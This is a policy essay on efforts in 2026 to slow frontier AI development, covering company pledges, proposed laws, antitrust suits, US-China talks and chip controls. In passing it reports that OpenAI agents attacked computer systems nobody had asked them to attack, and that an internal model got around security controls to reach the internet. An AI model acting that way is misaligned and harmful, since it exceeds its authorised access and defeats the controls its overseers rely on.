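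Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, notes that Anthropic cited the 1987 missile treaty as a precedent and then explained why an AI agreement would be harder. It said that missile verification took decades to build, that training runs are easier to hide than silos, and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Scientific American quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, as doubting that Anthropic really wanted to slow down.

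In late July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They signed as individuals, according to The AI Daily Brief, and argued that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of progress (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signatories held stronger views than the statement expressed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, for example, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he called the number very approximate.

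Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

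Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, but his plan also called for coordination among companies in democracies and with authoritarian governments. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk and Hassabis also agreed in public that day, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier.

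OpenAI did delay training its most powerful models that month, but for a different reason: an internal model had gotten around security controls and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

The White House accord of 29 September concerned safety controls rather than pace. Under its terms, as Mascellino (2026) describes them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

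- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

None of these people can stop a release on the public's behalf. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so Huang signed the accord even though he opposed a slowdown. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord says governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters this was only "a start", according to Basu.

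### Anthropic's two versions of a law

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and federal law would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

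Amodei changed his position on all three points six weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now wanted government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test frontier models. He wanted the government to be able to block public releases and internal training through a defined administrative process. He also wanted federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes his view that companies that obey the new rules should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

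The main addition was a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Under the proposed law, a developer that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei would also let the government block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

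Anthropic also took several steps on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei described them as experiments rather than permanent commitments:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work.
- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
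- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse.
- It began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier in the year.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much time the steps would buy. Its figures, which Lifland (2026) gives in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are medians with wide uncertainty:

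| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The two estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout rapid progress. The six-week postponement would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is postponed. Amodei was describing the commercial cost, which could be high even if the gain in safety is small.

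### Limits that the companies did not choose

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing unspecified national security concerns. Anthropic complied by suspending both models for all users, and restored access on 1 July. Soon afterwards, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

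These orders were binding and took effect faster than any treaty or statute could have. But they restricted who could use a finished model and did not stop Anthropic from training the next one.

They also gave companies a reason to want a law. A developer that has lost its best products for nearly three weeks without a full explanation may prefer a rule it can plan around. Amodei asked in November for a process that would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and the October draft would have required the government to prove its case in court. Anthropic might accept a formal power to block models partly because the government had already used an informal one.

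| Step | Form | Effect on the pace of development | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Company policy | A pause in some conditions, which several companies have narrowed | The company |
| California's law, 2025 | Statute | None directly | The legislature |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Government order | None directly, though it stopped use for nearly three weeks | The government |
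| Staff letter, July 2026 | Statement | None | Nobody needs to |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary accord | None | Any signatory |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Proposed statute | None unless Congress passes it | Not in force |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Company policy | A short delay | Anthropic |

The only steps in this list that slow development directly are company policies. The law and the government order bind the companies, but they regulate disclosure and access.

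### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Lawfare points out that this creates a problem for anyone designing a pause. To be credible, a pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but the more precisely competitors write this down, the more it looks like a contract to keep products off the market.

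Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they want an injunction and triple damages.

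Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

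The suit may well fail, because courts do not usually infer an agreement just from competitors making similar public statements, and the companies had not fixed a common pace. Lehane's remark is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, though sharing safety research is easier to defend than limiting output. But even a failed suit can discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter safety work that would clearly benefit the public.

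The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request a ruse.

Existing law allows a narrower option. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Hammond would use it for a consortium that pays for outside evaluations and coordinates delays. The administration called a general exemption moat-digging and might refuse this too, but two weeks after the September statements it was willing to have the same competitors meet regularly on safety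 standards.

Antitrust law is a good explanation for why the companies have no private agreement on pace, but not for why no law limits it. Companies may lobby together for a statute without breaking the Sherman Act, and a limit that Congress imposed on all of them would not be an agreement between competitors.

### Investors, foreign rivals and the missing definition

Investors are a less clear obstacle than the companies' critics expected. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, after Amodei announced the six-week training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence. The company had been listed for less than two weeks, its shares had fallen below their offering price the week before, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over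 the weekend. Investors may also have decided that six weeks hardly mattered, and they have not yet had to react to a delay of a year.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests its executives see a conflict. Altman said in September that the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its listing after warning investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose existential risks.

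Amodei had argued that American companies could slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese companies, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so a purely American limit could not be enough. Amodei mentions international coordination much less in his second essay than in his first, and he supports three bills that would tighten export controls on China.

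Nobody has settled what a slowdown would consist of, either. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that this confuses the political debate, because opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want. Even among supporters, the AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei would block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

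### Sacks's challenge and the charge of self-interest

Trump's adviser David Sacks answered the September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. "The easiest way not to build superintelligence", he wrote, was for the companies to agree not to build it. He told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and to stop asking for government approval of models as a substitute for product liability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He had also argued that a domestic slowdown would help adversaries, so he was probably daring the companies more than advising them.

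The dare was partly fair. Any developer can legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic showed in November, and Altman had already accepted that OpenAI could act on safety without legislation. But if the companies had followed Sacks's advice to "agree", they would have done what consumers sued them for five days later, and a government adviser cannot protect them from a private suit.

His case for liability is also weaker for the largest disasters. Because liability makes companies pay after they cause harm, it gives them good reason to prevent harms they could afford to pay for, but much less reason to prevent a disaster so large that the company would not survive to pay. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation.

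Slowing down alone might still be worth it if the danger is great enough. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that frontier developers were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. He reasoned that if carrying on is dangerous for the developer itself, it is better off stopping regardless of what the others do, and its stopping makes it easier for them to stop. He added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Most executives evidently did not think the danger was that great, or did not think their own company would cause the disaster.

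Karpf makes a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf says is winning the race. The company wants the government to make rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can be independent without state power behind them. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it, while evaluators without legal authority may end up applying for much better-paid jobs at the companies they assess.

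Karpf's charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Rules on evaluators and audits are easiest for a company that has already adopted them. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would burden the leader more, because a company that was catching up would not have to wait and the gap would narrow. The tighter controls on chips for China that Anthropic supports clearly favour the side that is ahead, although that side is the United States as a whole.

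### Leaders, laggards and parity

The first well-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Musk signed it while he was setting up xAI, which did not yet have a model. OpenAI, which was ahead, did not agree to the pause. The parity explanation predicts this, since the leader had the most to lose from an equal stop.

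In 2026 the call came from a company at or near the front, and the heads of companies that arguably trailed it agreed. If US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, they are close to parity, and in the worked example from the second section, parity makes equal limits worth signing for both sides.

But parity does not explain the timing. Several American companies had been within months of each other since at least 2024, and none of their chief executives proposed an industry-wide slowdown then. By September 2026, the race looked more dangerous to the people running it. Perceived danger also mattered in Lippert's European cases, although there it came from a rival's forces. Amodei stresses in his essay the danger from his own company's products as much as from anyone else's.

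The lock-in explanation fits in part. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A speed limit that everyone obeyed would roughly preserve the ranking. However, Britain and the United States had a reason to lock in naval ratios in 1922 because they expected to lose their position soon, and nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic expected this. The quick agreement of companies further back is also hard to interpret, because they gave up very little by agreeing in public.

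None of the companies has openly built up its capabilities as a bargaining chip. Anthropic's strategy is closer to Hayes's 1974 recommendation that the United States make a modest cut first and challenge its rival to match it. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says that competitors have copied Anthropic's practices when job candidates cited them. OpenAI matched the promise on evaluators within hours. The 14-day wait will be a better test, because a rival that copies it will give up some research time.

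### DuPont and the ozone layer

Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans, once faced a similar choice. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health. It then fought regulation for about a decade, and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely.

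In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. By then it believed it could sell substitutes within about five years if customers had a reason to buy them. The substitutes would cost much more, so few customers would switch without regulation. A worldwide rule would create the market and stop foreign producers from taking DuPont's customers. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

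Early in 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1975 promise, much as Sanders reminded the AI companies of theirs. The company replied on 4 March that the science did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month a panel led by NASA, the US space agency, reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

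DuPont kept its promise only after an independent scientific body made it hard to dispute that the promise's condition had been met. AI companies promise to act when risks become critical, but each company largely decides for itself whether that has happened. Licensed testers with a legal duty to report could fill the scientific body's role for AI.

DuPont is a weaker comparison when it comes to money, because CFCs brought in about 2% of its revenue and it had something else to sell to the same customers. A frontier developer has no substitute for better models, which are most of what Anthropic sells, so a ban on more capable AI is much harder for it to accept than the ozone treaty was for DuPont. A speed limit would be easier to accept, since customers would keep paying for existing models while they waited and the company would spend less on training. DuPont's history therefore suggests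 that AI companies will support rules they can meet more cheaply than their rivals, and perhaps a slower pace, well before they support a ceiling on capabilities.

### How a company differs from a state

A state that falls behind in weapons may fear for its survival, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its independence. AI researchers can also leave for a competitor or quit in protest, while the Soviet Union could not hire away American missile designers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns in September and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Employees can therefore push a company towards restraint in a way few weapons scientists could push their governments.

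Companies also have fewer ways to bind themselves than governments, which can write almost any limit into a treaty. Competing companies that agreed to the same terms might be breaking the law, and their customers could sue.

On the other hand, companies do not have to rely on each other's promises if a government will enforce a limit on all of them. Inspection is also easier, because a regulator can demand access to a company's computers and keep what it finds from rivals. This should make binding limits easier to reach among American companies than between governments, if Congress and the president want them.

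## What have the United States and China accepted, and how far apart are they?

Congress could bind every developer in the United States, but a limit that also covered Chinese developers would need the Chinese government's consent. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had accepted a binding limit on AI development.

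### The gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Developers do not all run the same tests, so a simple average would mislead. Epoch instead assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability *C* exceeds the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

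score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these values together and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) has a capability of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) has 150.

The gap in months is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the lag was about five months. The Chinese models that followed in November and December scored slightly lower, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, the difference of 8.7 points is about seven and a half months of progress. The lag can therefore change by a few months within a season, depending on who released a model last.

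The gap in months between the United States and China seems to have narrowed in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the gap between the two countries has probably been about four months as well.

But the average difference was still about 8 points. Gaining 8 points in four months is a rate of about 24 points a year, much faster than the 14 a year that Epoch AI measured after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The Chinese lag in months probably shrank mainly because the frontier sped up, and much less because Chinese models came closer in ability.

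In another widely cited estimate, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the difference as 2.7%. Such a percentage is hard to interpret because a small difference in score can represent months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro led Qwen3-Max by 8.7 points, which was less than 6% of Gemini's score, yet those points took more than half a year to gain.

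In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 prefers to measure models by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. This measure has an economic meaning that an index lacks, but it depends on which tasks the tester picks.

These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models they considered dangerous, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models may be wider than the gap between their public models, though Chinese developers may be holding models back too.

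### Counting chips instead of scores

The gap is much wider in computing power. Epoch's table gives speculative estimates of about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, roughly 33 times fewer. By these estimates, Qwen3-Max used less computing power than OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier.

Chinese developers have used their limited computing power efficiently. Another Alibaba model, from July 2025, scored 145.3 with about one-seventieth of the computing power used for Grok 3, which had scored 138.7 in February. Better methods evidently made up for having fewer chips, at least for a while.

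Chips also determine how many copies of a model a country can run. This matters more once AI systems do research, because a country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. Caixin's summary of the Stanford figures also lists 50 notable American models, 30 Chinese ones, and $285.9 billion in American private investment. China leads in research publications and robots, so a measure of how widely factories use AI might favour China.

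The United States and China are close on AI test scores but far apart on computing power, so they could disagree about whether they are at parity, as Washington and Moscow did over launchers and warheads. An equal cap on computing power would be the simplest limit for inspectors to check, but it would require the United States to give up far more than China.

### What the two governments announced

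Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit there by an American president in nine years. The two sides agreed to talk about AI safety protocols, which a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima took as a sign of how fiercely they compete. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists run by Stanford's DigiChina project, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

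Officials returned to the subject on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called their exchanges on economic issues "candid, in-depth and constructive". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used those meetings to press for a channel for AI incidents.

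Xi's state visit ended on 25 September with agreement on a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the State Council, China's cabinet, describing both in nearly identical wording.

The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the State Council's English text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency. The disagreement is harmless, but it is a reason to check an American account of a joint decision against the Chinese one.

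Neither text imposes any limits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries and extended their trade truce by two months. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

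That article mainly covers Bessent's 10 November speech in New York. He expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had found in September that nobody had defined which incidents would count.

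Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Beijing does not appear to have published an account of this understanding. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it would work.

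In November 2024 Xi and President Biden set a clearer precedent by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but is vaguer about them. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day on a computer's recommendation is "involved" in each decision, but perhaps not in a useful sense.

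| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | The next exchange will occur "by November 2026" | The next exchange will occur "in November 2026" |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in the September statement |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Agreed, according to Bessent | No published account apparent |

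It is unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments probably counted the pre-summit talks as the first. By early December neither government appears to have reported a separate November session or its results. The leaders may have treated their meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange. They were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

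These steps resemble the 1963 hotline more than any of the treaties that capped weapons, because neither government has to slow down or give anything up to answer a message. A channel for incidents could still be valuable. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing would need to find out quickly that Washington had not ordered it.

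### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei's September essay sets out a ladder of possible agreements with China, from bans on narrow dangerous uses of AI to full pacing. He wants the United States to try for coordination "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The table compares his four rungs with what the governments had done by early December:

| Rung | What the parties would restrict | How hard it would be to check | What exists |
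|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Particular applications, such as the design of biological weapons | Hard, because users can hide what they do | A verbal understanding on military decisions |
| Testing before release | Publication of untested models | Fairly easy for public models | A plan to compare testing methods |
| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Use of new models to build their successors | Very hard without access to developers' computers | Nothing |
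| Full pacing | The overall rate of progress | Very hard, with no agreed unit of capability | Nothing |

A ban on narrow uses of AI could work with little monitoring if neither government much wants what it gives up. The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons, for example, and neither would gain from helping terrorists make them. But the Soviet Union also renounced biological weapons and kept a secret programme, so Washington could be wrong about what a rival wants.

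Testing before release may be easier for China to accept than for the United States. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass security assessments before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. These assessments deal largely with forbidden political content, so a joint standard would need different tests, but Chinese companies and regulators are used to the procedure. No U.S. federal law requires approval before release.

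A speed limit is much harder. Each country would have to trust that the other's developers were not using new models for secret research. A speed limit would also roughly preserve the American lead, and the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 that would have done the same for missiles. China might want an exemption until its developers caught up, but that would defeat much of the purpose for the United States.

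### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead follows from arithmetic. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and cut their speed by half, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so the lead lasts 14 months, and by then they are seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. If they cut their speed by a quarter, the lead lasts 28 months, but the total delay is still seven months.

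With a four-month lead, the United States could delay by a total of four months before China caught up. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On either of Epoch's estimates, the United States could not delay that long on its own without letting China overtake it. The waiting period he proposed in November would cause an estimated delay of about two months, which would fit within the lead but use up a good part of it.

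The arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American developers slowed down. That may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American research and can train on the output of American models. If half of China's speed depended on American progress, a seven-month lead would allow 14 months of delay. But an American slowdown could also help Chinese companies recruit researchers and win customers, so they might speed up.

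Amodei also assumes that losing the lead would be worse than continuing to race. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled AI would be equally disastrous whichever country built it has less reason to treat the lead as a fixed limit on how far to slow down, and would base that decision more on the danger of the race.

Amodei's reasoning explains why he combines talks with tighter chip controls. In November he described his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for establishing the incident channel. If chip controls lengthen the American lead, American developers could spend more time on safety. But China would be negotiating under restrictions that the United States intended to keep regardless of what China agreed to.

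### What Beijing might want from AI arms control

American analysts often suspect that a government that is behind wants limits to hold back the leader. Some evidence supports this reading of China. After the May summit, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A general easing of tension would help Chinese developers close the gap.

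However, a laggard that wanted to stop the leader would probably propose a ceiling on capabilities, which would let it catch up. None of the statements from the 2026 summits contains such a proposal from Beijing. After the September visit, the Chinese foreign ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

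The National Institute for Public Policy suspects that Beijing wants a treaty in order to break it. That suspicion would make most sense if China were pushing for strict bans that nobody could check. At UN talks in April 2018, China did support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined these weapons so narrowly, including only systems that nobody could switch off once they had started, that the ban would cover almost no weapon an army would want.

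This record suggests that China supports bans that require little of it, not that it plans to cheat. A state has no need to break a rule that doesn't restrict its programmes. In AI, China has so far promised only to talk and to send warnings, so there is little it could plan to cheat on. The theory of planned cheating would deserve more weight if Beijing offered to slow its developers down while refusing inspection.

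Chinese official texts describe a common interest. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to stay under human control and urged countries, especially major powers, to be prudent about its military uses. It also opposed technological monopolies and measures that stop other countries from developing AI. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) wrote that the May summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

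Public texts are weak evidence of what a government wants, and Chinese archives on the subject are closed. A common interest in preventing accidents and terrorism is still plausible, because China would suffer from them too, and it fits the agreements Beijing has confirmed. Nothing in the texts suggests that China would accept a slower pace. Its 2023 initiative treats access to AI as something other countries are entitled to, which would be hard to reconcile with a limit that left China permanently behind.

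Beijing may well want several of these things at once. Maurer found the same mixture of motives in the American government of 1972, when some officials wanted stability from a treaty and others wanted an advantage from it. An offer that required concessions, such as a proposal from Washington to inspect both countries' largest data centres, would tell the motives apart. A government that only wanted to gain time would probably stall, while one that feared accidents more than inspection might bargain over the terms.

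### Chip controls as a bargaining chip

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Shortly before, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the country should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The controls therefore began as a way to preserve an advantage and came with no offer to negotiate.

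They may have worked in part. The difference in training compute is consistent with Chinese developers being short of chips, although American companies have also had far more money to spend. The effect on capability has been smaller, with a lag of only several months despite a 33-fold difference in computing power. That effect may grow if research comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI agents.

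Since 2025 the United States has also traded the controls away, piece by piece:

- In April 2025 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules. In July it reversed the decision, and Bessent described the restriction as a negotiating chip from the trade talks.
- At the end of October 2025 Trump and Xi made a wider deal in South Korea. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese promise to "effectively eliminate" export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In return, the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.
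- In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

China wanted the chip controls eased and Washington was willing to ease them, which meets two of the conditions under which American weapons worked as leverage in the Cold War. But in these deals, the easing was exchanged for minerals and money. Neither government appears to have publicly offered to trade chips for a limit on AI, and neither September statement connects the AI dialogue with chip controls.

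Each sale for another purpose leaves the United States with less to offer in exchange for a limit on AI. The controls also have supporters who would resist any trade, including Amodei. Quartz quoted him as saying that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, and Semafor reported in January 2026 that he saw the controls as one way to help democracies stay ahead. American negotiators had similar trouble with cruise missiles, which the Pentagon came to value too much to give up.

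China also has leverage. ABC News reported that almost eleven months after the rare-earth deal, the White House was still working with Beijing to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels". American officials might reasonably conclude that China can be slow to deliver concessions. Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion from the chip rules that Washington has tightened, relaxed and tightened again since 2022.

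Export controls have not prevented talks, since the two leaders met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026 while many restrictions remained in force. Before the May visit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) expected China to ask for relief from the controls, so the controls may even have given Beijing a reason to meet. They are more likely to obstruct a binding limit, because if China accepted a speed limit while the United States kept withholding chips, it would be agreeing to stay behind in both capability and the chips needed to catch up.

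An exchange of chips for limits would also be awkward to arrange, because China could abandon a limit on development within days, while the United States could not recall chips already in Chinese data centres. Washington could reduce this risk by releasing chips in yearly batches, with each batch depending on inspections of the data centres that use them. Inspectors would be checking chips that the United States had supplied, which is easier than searching for chips that China made or smuggled in. But this would work only while Chinese developers still needed American chips, and China is spending heavily to end that dependence.

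## How long would a lead leave room for an AI agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to stop improving their most capable models, each would worry that the other was continuing in secret. The agreement would hold only while each could detect cheating and respond before the other gained a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long this response window would stay open and concludes that it would shrink every month even if both countries kept their word.

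### How a laggard catches a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model the laggard improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. Each month the learning closes a fixed share of the capability gap, so the laggard advances at a speed of

*a* + *δG*

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that it closes by learning. When the leader stops, the gap narrows and the laggard has less left to learn. Near the end it depends almost entirely on its own research. If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, and the laggard's own research runs at a constant speed, the number of months it needs to catch up is

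*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*)

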